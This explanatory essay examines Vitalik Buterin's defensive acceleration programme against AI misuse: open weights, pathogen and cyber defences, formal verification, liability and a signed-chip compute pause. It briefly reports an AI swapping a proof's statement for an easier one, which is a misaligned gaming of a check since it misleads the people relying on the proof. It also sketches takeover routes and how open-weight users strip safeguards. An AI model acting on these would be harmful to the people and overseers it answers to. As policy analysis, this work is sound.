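# Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration as an answer to AI misuse

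## What Buterin proposed, and what it is an alternative to

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a programme for dealing with dangerous technologies, including AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced it in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants the world to speed up the development of technologies that protect people, and to favour those that don't give more power to a central authority. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

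AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making a pathogen. For AI, Buterin's programme is an alternative to the usual way of preventing misuse, which is to change the model or limit who can access it. He would rather strengthen the software, buildings and public health measures that an attacker has to get past.

### The usual defences, and what open weights do to them

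AI developers rely mainly on three kinds of measure. Model safeguards stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, they filter its inputs and outputs, and they monitor accounts for suspicious use. Access controls limit who may use a model or some of its capabilities. For example, a company might check customers' identities, or open its strongest biology features only to approved laboratories. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against theft, since a thief who has them can run the model without the company.

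All of this depends on the weights staying on computers the developer controls. Some developers instead release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A downloaded model keeps its refusals, because training wrote them into the weights, but a user can remove them with some further training. Buterin calls that extra step a "speed-bump" in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Filters and monitoring offer less protection, because they run on the developer's servers and a user with a private copy can leave them out. Access controls end with the first unrestricted download. Weight security no longer serves a purpose for that model, because anyone can download the weights.

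### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which praised technology and the markets that build it and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had been gaining followers for some months. Its members think technological progress in general should go faster. In November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and much of the public argument that followed was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast. Buterin published his essay on 27 November.

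Buterin sympathized with e/acc and thought regulators had been far too slow with Covid tests and malaria vaccines. He was less comfortable with the movement's enthusiasm for weapons, which seemed to him to assume that the dominant military power will reliably be on the right side, now and later. The OpenAI affair also made him wary of the opposite camp's remedies. The company had given a non-profit board the power to check its commercial side for safety. As Buterin saw it, five unaccountable people then acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until the staff threatened to leave.

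When Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, he remarked that both enthusiasts for faster AI and people frightened of AI had praised the essay. Buterin's explanation was that he had taken seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that it might make a totalitarian world government possible.

### The argument of "My techno-optimism"

Buterin begins with the benefits of technology. Life expectancy has risen over the past century thanks to better food, sanitation and medicine, and the world wars and the Spanish flu appear on the chart only as temporary dips. He concludes that delaying progress by even a decade would do great harm. But he thinks progress needs deliberate direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate pushed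 engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He argues that the pursuit of profit alone leads the world to develop too much of some technologies and too little of others.

Buterin thinks the good record of past technology is a poor guide to AI. He takes seriously the possibility that AI belongs with the events in which a more capable species displaced a weaker one, which are much rarer than inventions like the printing press and the aeroplane that alarmed people and turned out well. A very intelligent machine would have reason to gather resources and protect itself whatever its final goal was, and humans could be in the way of both. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everybody. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9%, slightly below his estimate from the year before.

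His other worry is about the people who control AI. Despots have never been able to watch everyone, and they have depended on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. AI can review surveillance footage, and a robot army has no conscripts for a despot's opponents to win over.

These two dangers call for opposite policies, and the essay centres on this conflict. The obvious protection against a runaway AI is to put AI under one strong body, and Buterin discusses a proposal for a multinational consortium that would build superintelligent AI on everyone's behalf. Such a body would be close to a world government. He sees "far too many plans" that give a small group of people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they use it wisely. Three years later, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he made the same objection to the essayist Scott Alexander's idea that safety-minded AI companies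 should get far enough ahead to make AI safe before their rivals catch up.

Buterin doubts that many competing AIs will keep one another in check. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, he told 80,000 Hours, a system twice as strong as its rival stays twice as strong. If growth speeds up as systems become more capable, the leader's advantage widens, and a single large breakthrough could put one system decisively ahead. His experience with Ethereum also supports this doubt. The share of the network running on its most popular software fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it.

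Buterin instead proposes to change the conditions under which people attack and defend. His main example is Switzerland, where much power lies with the cantons and voters decide major questions by referendum. He credits both good political strategy and the mountains, because a country that is hard to invade can manage with a loose government. He says something similar of the hill peoples of Zomia, in upland South-East Asia, who kept out of the reach of states. He finds the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy.

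This analogy rests on a handful of places and proves less than Buterin needs. Castles also favoured the defender, but they benefited the lords who owned them. Buterin noticed this difficulty, and in the 2025 essay he says he means defence as in Switzerland, not as in medieval feudalism. A technology therefore has to make attack harder without leaving everyone dependent on whoever owns the defences.

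The essay's second argument for defence is probably stronger than the one about mountains. Groups are bad at deciding together whom to punish. Buterin learned this while advising Gitcoin Grants, in which many small donors jointly decide how to divide a pool of money among public projects. He suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's share as well as to increase it, and many participants hated the idea. Because group decisions about punishment go wrong so easily, even democratic organizations tend to leave them to a central board. Good defences make such decisions necessary less often. If computers are secure, the state has less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If individuals have good tools for blocking abuse and spotting scams, there is less reason to fight over censorship, and if vaccines arrive quickly, the authorities need not track down superspreaders. Buterin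 admits that defence does not work everywhere. For example, people do not want to wear body armour all the time.

Buterin also admits that defensive acceleration leaves the problem of superintelligent AI largely unsolved. For that problem, he suggests building tools that work closely with people, and eventually brain-computer interfaces, so that humans remain part of whatever becomes superintelligent. This proposal is far more speculative than the rest of the essay, and the case for better defences against misuse does not depend on it.

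### The polls

Buterin ran polls on three social media platforms to show that the public shares his distrust of central control. He asked people to choose between letting a single entity monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start and delaying such AI by ten years for everyone. The monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

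Buterin conceded that each poll was small but thought the uniform results made up for it. They do not, because the respondents came from his own followers. Within two days, the scientist Michael Nielsen pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to dislike centralized solutions. Asking similar people nine times does not remove that bias. The question also offered no third option. Respondents were voting against a monopolist, which does not describe a company that sells its model to nearly everyone but checks the identity of people who want a few risky capabilities. The polls are some evidence that Buterin's audience fears monopoly more than delay, but they provide little evidence about ordinary access controls.

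### An older idea with a political condition

Buterin credits the core of d/acc to earlier work on differential technology development, the idea of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues point out that technologies alter one another's risks (for example, low-emission energy reduces the risks from fossil fuels). They therefore propose that governments and funders influence which technologies arrive first, and they think this approach is particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

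Buterin writes that, to an effective altruist, d/acc is a re-branding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. With that emphasis, d/acc rules out a state surveillance network, even one good enough to catch every would-be bioterrorist, because everyone's safety would then depend on the people running it. Someone interested only in the balance of risks might welcome the same network as a protective technology that arrived in time.

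Nielsen considered the essay a thoughtful account of what it means to take differential technology development seriously, but raised some difficulties. Most technologies have both protective and harmful uses, and nuclear states have long described their weapons as defensive. Buterin had already granted that the edges are blurred, but argued that the same is true of "freedom", which people still find worth pursuing. Funding is a harder problem because safety is a public good, so the people who supply it capture little of its value (Nielsen's example is the makers of Covid vaccines). Buterin did not explain in the 2023 essay how the market should change. Nielsen worried most about "recipes for ruin", which are technologies that are easy to make, able to wreck civilization and impossible to govern once people know how to build them. If such recipes exist, he thought, d/acc is a good start but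 does not help people avoid discovering them.

### What goes wrong if one element is missing

In January 2025 Buterin explained why he wants all the elements together by dropping them one at a time.

Without defence, Buterin's proposal would be a decentralized version of e/acc, which means spreading powerful technology widely and hoping for the best. This might prevent a dictatorship by whichever group one fears most. But Buterin argues that where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. The approach also doesn't help if AIs come to overpower humans in general.

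Defence without decentralization requires trusting a central authority. Buterin's extreme example is a thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to inspect, but he also worries about milder forms, such as secrecy in biotechnology. He objects that the danger often comes from the central authority itself, and uses Covid as evidence. He writes that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory measures produced a lasting political backlash. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, so the first example carries less weight than the other two. All three concern mistakes by public bodies, which are a reason to want checks on a central authority but don't show that a decentralized response would have done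 better.

The last variant keeps decentralized defence but gives up acceleration, slowing technology or economic growth instead. Buterin objects to what would be lost, and he also thinks the arrangement is unstable, because in anything short of a totalitarian world, whoever cheats most discreetly gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but says it cannot work forever. This rules out slowing down as a permanent policy, but not a temporary pause in an emergency, which he considers in the same essay.

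### Resilience without Buterin's politics

Much of what Buterin wants built falls under the broader idea of societal resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm even when attackers have capable AI. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring each country's resilience by how vulnerable it is, how well it can cope with harm, and how well it can adapt.

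One can want all of this without sharing Buterin's distrust of authority. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) provide the clearest recent example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They sort opinion along two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects on the world. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing the technology down. Another group sees the bottlenecks clearly but wants to keep existing institutions as they are. The "missing quadrant"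 is for people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Buterin's. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections beyond making the models behave well and keeping them from spreading. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. But while Buterin asks how to avoid depending on established institutions, they see those institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, though in need of serious reform. Their argument for resilience does not require anyone to release model weights, and it would still hold if governments ran most of the defences.

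Other supporters of resilience are even further from d/acc. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* covers protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures and help with cyber defence for organizations that cannot easily pay for it, a list that overlaps heavily with Buterin's. In the United States, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological resilience as a matter of national security. Its programme includes detection and faster response, which Buterin also wants. It also includes screening orders for synthetic genetic material and better ways of tracing attacks to the people responsible, so that the prospect of being caught deters attackers.

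## How defensive technology is meant to make misuse fail

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin sorts defences by the kind of attack they have to stop. He first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. In the world of atoms, physical defence deals with large threats, such as missiles and broken supply lines, and biological defence deals with small ones, mainly pathogens. In the world of bits, cyber defence covers cases where reasonable people can agree who the attacker is, such as a thief breaking into someone's digital wallet, and information defence covers cases where they often disagree, such as what counts as misinformation.

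In *d/acc*, Buterin matches three of these domains to the ways a runaway AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. A person who uses AI to do harm could use the same three methods, so the same defences apply to misuse.

That list has no separate route for physical defence. Buterin mainly wants physical defence to help people survive when supplies fail, because he expects disrupted supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. He would like homes and villages to produce their own electricity and food, and he admires Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected. But one company runs Starlink, which makes it an awkward model for a programme against central control.

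Buterin's favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. Users vote on each note, but a majority is not enough for X to display it. An algorithm fits two numbers to each note, one for general helpfulness and one for political slant, and two to each user, one for slant and one for how readily that user approves of notes. If left-leaning users praise a left-leaning note, the algorithm attributes their votes to shared slant. Approval that slant cannot explain raises the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the notes that score well. One of the top notes Buterin found when he looked through the results corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for Covid deaths as a daily one. The system can be slow, and during the war in Gaza some notes appeared a day late,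 when readers had already made up their minds. Critics also worry that governments with many fake accounts can vote notes down.

### Stopping a plague after its release

Biological defence, as Buterin describes it, aims to keep the release of a pathogen from growing into a pandemic, even if nobody catches the person who made it. It starts with early detection. Laboratories can check sewage for unusual pathogens, and anyone can search public social media posts for a sudden rise in people who say they feel ill. Buterin thinks such searches might have revealed Covid about a month earlier. A government cannot easily hide an outbreak if these tools are open to everyone.

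Clean indoor air slows the spread of a disease even before anyone has noticed it. An infected person who talks in a closed room keeps adding virus to the air, where it lingers. In Buterin's example, filters or ultraviolet light remove a typical particle in a minute, when it would otherwise stay in the room for an hour. People can then use cheap tests to decide whether to stay at home, and wear masks when the other measures fail.

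The last step is a vaccine that many places can make from published instructions. Buterin prefers nasal sprays, partly because people can administer them without a specialist. The first Covid vaccines reduced symptoms but did much less to prevent transmission, and he hopes a nasal vaccine will block the virus where it enters. In 2023 he wanted vaccines to be available within a month of the start of an outbreak. By 2024 he was describing a process that would turn a newly sequenced virus into a vaccine within a few days. Neither timetable leaves much time for trials, and outsiders cannot tell whether a vaccine works just by inspecting its published instructions.

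*d/acc* opens with a story about how defensive technology might work in 2042. Prediction markets give a 60% chance that a new virus will cause at least 10,000 cases. Scientists sequenced it yesterday, and owners of pocket air testers can already download an update that detects it. Vaccine instructions should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on the filters in their buildings, while a man with an immune condition lets his AI assistant choose restaurants with clean air. Two months later the disease is gone. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive, which together with the filters was enough to stop the spread.

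These defenses would make an outbreak shrink if they brought the average number of people each case infects below 1. Buterin's story gives only one of the numbers used here, the 60% of people who follow the alerts, and the rest are illustrative. Suppose each case would infect 3 others without any defenses, and air filtering halves this to 1.5. If each person who follows the alerts passes on 80% less, alerts cut transmission by 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Alerts alone would then reduce the 3 to 3 × 0.52 = 1.56. The outbreak still grows with either measure alone, but with both, each case infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.78 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

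| New infections per case without defences | Filtering only | Alerts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.12 | 1.56 |
| 18 | 9 | 9.36 | 4.68 |

Starting from 1,000 cases, ten rounds of infection at 0.78 leave about 80 new cases in the last round, while ten rounds at 1.56 produce about 85,000. The two measures together leave 26% of the original transmission, so they stop a disease only if each case would otherwise infect fewer than about 3.8 people. The margin is thin even for the less contagious disease, because the 0.78 rises to 1.02 if only 40% of people follow the alerts. Multiplying the two effects also assumes that they are independent and that people mix evenly, but those who ignore alerts may well spend time together.

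The bottom row of the table takes its starting value from a "super plague" that Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, with a 45% death rate and a long incubation period. He suggested that air cleaning could cut the number of people each case infects from 18 to 9 or even less. At 9, the alerts from the 2042 story would fall far short of stopping it. With the same alerts, air cleaning would have to remove about 90% of transmission to bring the number below 1. Until a vaccine arrives, success against the worst pathogens depends heavily on how well the air cleaning works.

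A new pathogen makes the other steps harder too. Buterin points out that existing sewage detectors are tuned to Covid's genetic sequence, so they would detect a modified Covid better than an unfamiliar pathogen. He thinks vaccines have much the same limitation. Filters, by contrast, can work before anyone has identified the virus.

Little of this chain is in place in 2026. Balvi, which grew out of a donation by Buterin and funds open-source work on airborne disease, has supported air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, as well as cheap tests and open vaccines. These scattered projects fall far short of the universal filtering in the 2042 story. In the 2024 interview Buterin complained that vaccine programmes had stalled after Covid and that he saw no real effort to put filters or ultraviolet light in every room. Two years later, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and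 colleagues were still proposing better detection and faster response as a national programme.

### Proving that software is safe

Cyber defence starts from a better position, because people already use some of it every day. One method is sandboxing, which runs a program in a closed compartment with few permissions. For example, a photo editor running in a web browser cannot freely open files on the computer. Many phones also contain a secure chip that acts as a small separate computer and can protect secret keys even if an attacker controls the rest of the phone. Both methods limit the damage from a software bug but do not fix the bug.

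Formal verification can rule out whole classes of mistakes. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, and then a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A computer checks every step of the proof. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries a limited number of inputs, the proof covers every possible input.

Buterin explains the idea with the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), where each number is the sum of the previous two. Every third number is even. A short argument proves that this continues forever, which checking a million examples could not do. After two odd numbers and an even one, the next three must again be odd, odd and even, so the pattern keeps repeating. One can write this argument in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, and have a computer check it. The same method works for programs because they are also mathematical objects.

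Machine-checked proofs have existed for almost sixty years, but they were so tedious to write that few programmers bothered. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, argues that AI removes this obstacle. An AI can work on a proof for hours without supervision, because the checker rejects every invalid step. A person then only has to check that the final statement is the right one. Buterin learned to do this carefully after an AI replaced the statement he had given it with an easier one.

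Kleppmann (2025) made a similar forecast earlier in *Prediction*, arguing that AI would bring formal verification from the fringe into mainstream software engineering. According to the Lean project (2026), a general-purpose AI has since converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the Lean language. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original.

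Buterin's larger hope is to verify whole systems, because the worst bugs often arise where two parts interact. Each part looks correct alone, and people struggle to reason about everything at once. His example is the messaging app Signal. Researchers have proved that someone who watches two phones agree on a key cannot tell that key from a random one, as long as a certain mathematical problem is as hard as experts believe. A further proof about the code that encrypts the messages would extend this guarantee from the design to the program on the user's phone. AI could also write very fast code that no human can easily read, and prove that it behaves exactly like a slower, readable version.

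Buterin expects software to divide into a small secure core, such as the central part of an operating system, and a large amount of careless code around it, much of it written by AI. He doesn't expect anyone to verify everything. The careless code would run in sandboxes so that its failures could not reach the user's money or private data.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something the user wants. The zlib theorem requires only that decompression recover the original data, so a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without making the file smaller. Buterin therefore recommends describing the desired behavior in several ways, such as tests, a readable version of the program and a list of properties, and checking that they agree.

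Buterin also acknowledges failures in verified software. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that a partly verified library produced different signatures on different kinds of computer. The fault was in a section for which nobody had completed a proof. Some years earlier, researchers found bugs in CompCert, a verified program that translates code into machine instructions. Its designers had assumed that another tool would catch numbers too large for a certain field. Hardware can also make verified software insecure, since an attacker near a device can sometimes work out its secret key from small changes in its power use.

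Security proofs like Signal's also assume that the underlying cryptography is sound. In October, Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin considers this assumption at risk from AI. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected. But a proof that relies on a weakened method no longer shows that a system is secure, even if the code is correct.

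### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Buterin believes that AI will eventually favour defenders of software. He asked 80,000 Hours to imagine a perfect bug-finding program that everyone, including attackers, can use. Developers would run it before releasing their code, leaving no bugs for attackers to find. In 2026 he called the danger from AI bug-finders severe but temporary. He cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had reached a similar view after using AI to search its own code. Mozilla reasoned that the number of defects is finite.

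But the world already runs on code that nobody checked in this way. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), a response to an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, notes that many systems cannot receive updates and that the owners of many others never install them. Finding and exploiting a flaw also seems easier than finding and fixing it. The short term therefore looks more dangerous, even if AI later writes much better software.

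This approach was tested in October, when security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them, and the project released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no one had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

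This is partly encouraging for Buterin, since people who wanted to repair PHP found the flaws, and fixes arrived before any known wave of attacks. But his perfect bug-finder works on code before its release, and these flaws were already on servers worldwide. Each server's operator had to install the fix in a hurry, and some organizations restricted their own services while they did so. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that in November the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The episode fits Buterin's picture of a difficult transition, but it provides little evidence about how long the transition will last.

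### When one weak domain is enough

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a more general objection, which Rob Wiblin put to Buterin in the 2024 interview. AI will probably speed up research in every direction, including some that may favour attackers. If even one of those allows a catastrophe, strong defences elsewhere may not matter.

Buterin replied that strong defence in one domain can make up for weak defence in another. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. He also thinks that secure computers would prevent an AI from taking over by hacking. He was less confident about the path to a well-defended world, because sudden technological jumps have often tempted people to risk using force.

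His reply works when an attack has to pass through several domains. If someone must break into a laboratory's computers to get a pathogen made, good cyber defence can stop the attack even where biological defence is poor. The reply fails when an attacker can do all the damage within the weakest domain. Secure software does not protect people from a virus that someone has already released. A single catastrophic pathogen is also unlike the cannon, which left survivors time to invent other fortifications.

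Wiblin added that biology is a particular worry because nobody can patch the human body the way developers can rewrite a program, almost at will, once they know its weakness. Buterin's best answer is to change people's surroundings, for example by cleaning the air. Even good defences may work only for a time. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Mohists of ancient China, who helped cities build better walls. These reduced the toll of invasions until siege technology improved.

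Many of the tools can also help attackers as well as defenders, as Nielsen had warned. A bug-finder helps whoever runs it first. In the interview Buterin imagined a "bio printer" in every village that could make vaccines, but in 2023 he had warned that anyone could already design a genetic sequence and have a laboratory deliver it within five days. Spreading machines that make biological material from a digital file could worsen that problem, unless their design strictly limits what they can produce. The case for d/acc is strongest for tools like air filters, for which it is much harder to think of a harmful use, and builders of other tools have an incentive to call them defensive. Buterin has seen something similar in Ethereum, where he said that when he praises a goal, people change perhaps 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as part of his vision.

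### Who pays for open defences

Nielsen pointed out that people who supply safety capture little of its value, and Buterin recognizes that d/acc makes this problem worse. Companies often make money by controlling something customers need, such as a patent or a closed platform, and part of Buterin's aim is to remove such control. Some open-source companies do well, but he concedes that important projects will need continuing support. In early 2025 the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

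Buterin guessed in 2024 that the basic biological measures would take at most $5 billion of public money, which is not a large sum by government standards. Balvi got its own funding by accident. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, gave Buterin a large share of their coins, and he passed many of them to an Indian Covid relief group. He expected the group to get perhaps $25 million for them, but it got about $470 million. More than half went to medical work in India, and another part went to Balvi.

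Buterin has spent years on ways to give public goods steadier funding without a central committee dividing the money. Quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, gives more from a shared pool to projects with many separate donors. It tends to reward popularity, so visible apps do well and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Jurors answer only a small sample of the questions, competing AI models answer the rest, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight.

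These schemes may well spend money better than a committee would, but governments or donors still have to provide it. Buterin accepts that markets alone will not pay for everything d/acc needs. He has also suggested liability rules to make owners secure their equipment.

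## How Buterin weighs open weights against restrictions

Defences like these take years to build, and AI may become dangerous sooner. Buterin therefore accepts that governments may have to restrain AI in the meantime. In *My techno-optimism* he described d/acc as a pragmatic kind of libertarianism that, if cultural pressure fails, tolerates government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. He did not specify which interventions he had in mind until 2025.

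### Licences, rival AIs and a possible ban (2023)

In 2023, many proposals for regulating AI involved licences, which would limit work on the most powerful AI to a few developers. Buterin granted that such rules might make extinction less likely, but he feared they would also make permanent, centralized totalitarianism more likely. He took his polls as a sign of why the public resisted such rules.

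Opponents of central control tended to favour what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many groups develop many AIs so that none becomes far stronger than the rest. He doubted that this balance would last because a small lead can widen, as he later told 80,000 Hours. Even if it did last, he wrote, humans would end up as pets. He had in mind Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live long, comfortable lives but superintelligent machines are completely in charge.

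He then asked whether a different combination might be more popular, in which governments would ban research on extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for biomedical AI, and require developers to make all other models open source. Mandatory openness would reduce the profit motive and give people more equal access. Buterin was asking about public opinion and did not work out the details, which matter a great deal for misuse. Because nobody can recall an open model, the ban would have to start below the level at which a model gives an attacker serious help, and that level may be well short of "extremely advanced". The biomedical exception is a problem too, since a model that is good at designing vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen.

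### SB 1047 and the search for a rule that lasts (January 2025)

The criticism of the 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that AI might match humans within three years and become superintelligent three years after that. In that case, they argued, the world also had to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin conceded that he had offered only vague appeals on this point, and he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

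Buterin began with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor had vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and modified versions that cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to do some safety testing before release, and would have faced liability if they took too little care. Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who called the bill a threat to open source, because the thresholds exempted all but the most powerful models. He thought even Llama 3, Meta's large open model, was probably below them.

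His own complaint was that the thresholds were too closely tied to the AI of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million, roughly a seventeenth of the main threshold. Developers were also shifting part of the cost from training a model to running it, as with OpenAI's o1. A rule based on training costs doesn't account for either change. Buterin also expected any government to exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. A legislature can revise a threshold, so only the objection about military exemptions is fundamental, and none of his own proposals except the pause described below does much to address it.

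### Who should pay for the damage

Buterin's first choice was legal liability, because a court can award damages without anyone having predicted what the next generation of AI would look like. He would place as much liability as possible on users, since they decide what the AI does, while the link between how a developer builds a model and how people later use it is often unclear. He also expects user liability to favour tools that closely follow a person's intentions over autonomous systems that might do something nobody asked for.

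Buterin worries that if companies carry the risk themselves, they may keep their models closed, check customers' identities, monitor what people do, quietly work with governments to cut off certain users, or lock out whole regions of the world. Some of these are ordinary measures AI developers take against misuse, but he counts them as harms that a good liability rule should minimize.

Liability is a weak deterrent for the many users who could never pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a careless user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a $10,000 precaution that removes the danger is worth taking. But a user with only $50,000 can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is just $50, far less than the precaution costs. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company has money to lose and will want some assurance that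 the product is safe. He still accepts the objection, so he would also hold liable the developers who build a model and the deployers who offer it as a service.

Buterin admits that deployer liability does little to control open models, which people can run without any deployer. He finds this manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. If they turn out to be open, he writes, deployer liability will not be very useful but will not do much harm either. This addresses the complaint that liability would crush open source, but deployer liability would still offer little protection against someone who misuses an open model.

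He then compares liability to a tax on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, they must use part of it (he suggests 20%) for public purposes. A company could then reduce its obligations by releasing its weights, but this would also let users run the model without its safeguards.

The most original part of the scheme would extend liability to the owners and operators of equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, in the course of causing a catastrophe. A hospital or a power company would have a financial reason to secure its systems, whichever model the attacker used. Courts might find this hard to apply fairly. After the PHP flaws of October 2026, for example, a court would have had to decide how quickly each site owner should have installed the fix. Small owners, like small users, may be unable to pay. Buterin himself warns against putting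 liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

Liability also does little to deter people who don't expect to be caught or don't care. Most of the scheme's value against deliberate misuse probably comes from the pressure on companies and equipment owners, and little from the user liability that Buterin prefers.

### A switch for the world's data centres

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years, which he calls a soft pause. A three-month training run would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years with a hundredth. He thinks even this short delay would be valuable, because people could accomplish as much in a year of treating AI as a wartime emergency as in a hundred years of complacency.

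Governments could prepare for this by requiring owners to register AI hardware and by verifying its location. Buterin also describes a more advanced method, in which manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI equipment but not in consumer devices. Once a week the chip would need three digital signatures from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If any of the three were missing, the equipment would stop.

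The same three signatures would authorize every device, so nobody could keep one machine running and leave the rest switched off. This would make it hard for a government to exempt its army. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would prevent the three bodies from giving them to a favoured user in secret.

This design fits Buterin's distrust of central authority fairly well, because the bodies can only stop everyone at once. But any one of them could still halt the world's AI data centres, whether by mistake or to extract a concession. If each body had an independent 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, for example, the chance that all three would sign every week for a year would be 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 86%. That leaves a 14% chance of an accidental halt. Accepting any two of the three signatures would make such accidents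 very rare, but then two bodies could keep the machines running after the third had seen a danger.

Buterin argues that the system would do developers little harm until someone used it. He also thinks that having to go online every week for a signature is annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the system to laptops. Because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power for several generations, he expects limits on hardware to stay relevant as the technology changes.

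Buterin would rather limit everyone equally than use export controls, which rest on trusting one's own side. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thought this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. He preferred to get countries to agree to limits, even though that is hard work.

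The soft pause does much less against misuse. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it on consumer hardware, which Buterin deliberately leaves alone. The pause would slow the training of more capable models, giving defenders time to deal with the existing ones. But defenders would also lose computing power. A company that uses a data centre to search its code for flaws would have to cut back, while an attacker with one good computer would not. The chips would also have to be in most of the world's AI hardware before an emergency, and Buterin proposes them only for new equipment. He expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and he calls both liability and the pause stopgaps.

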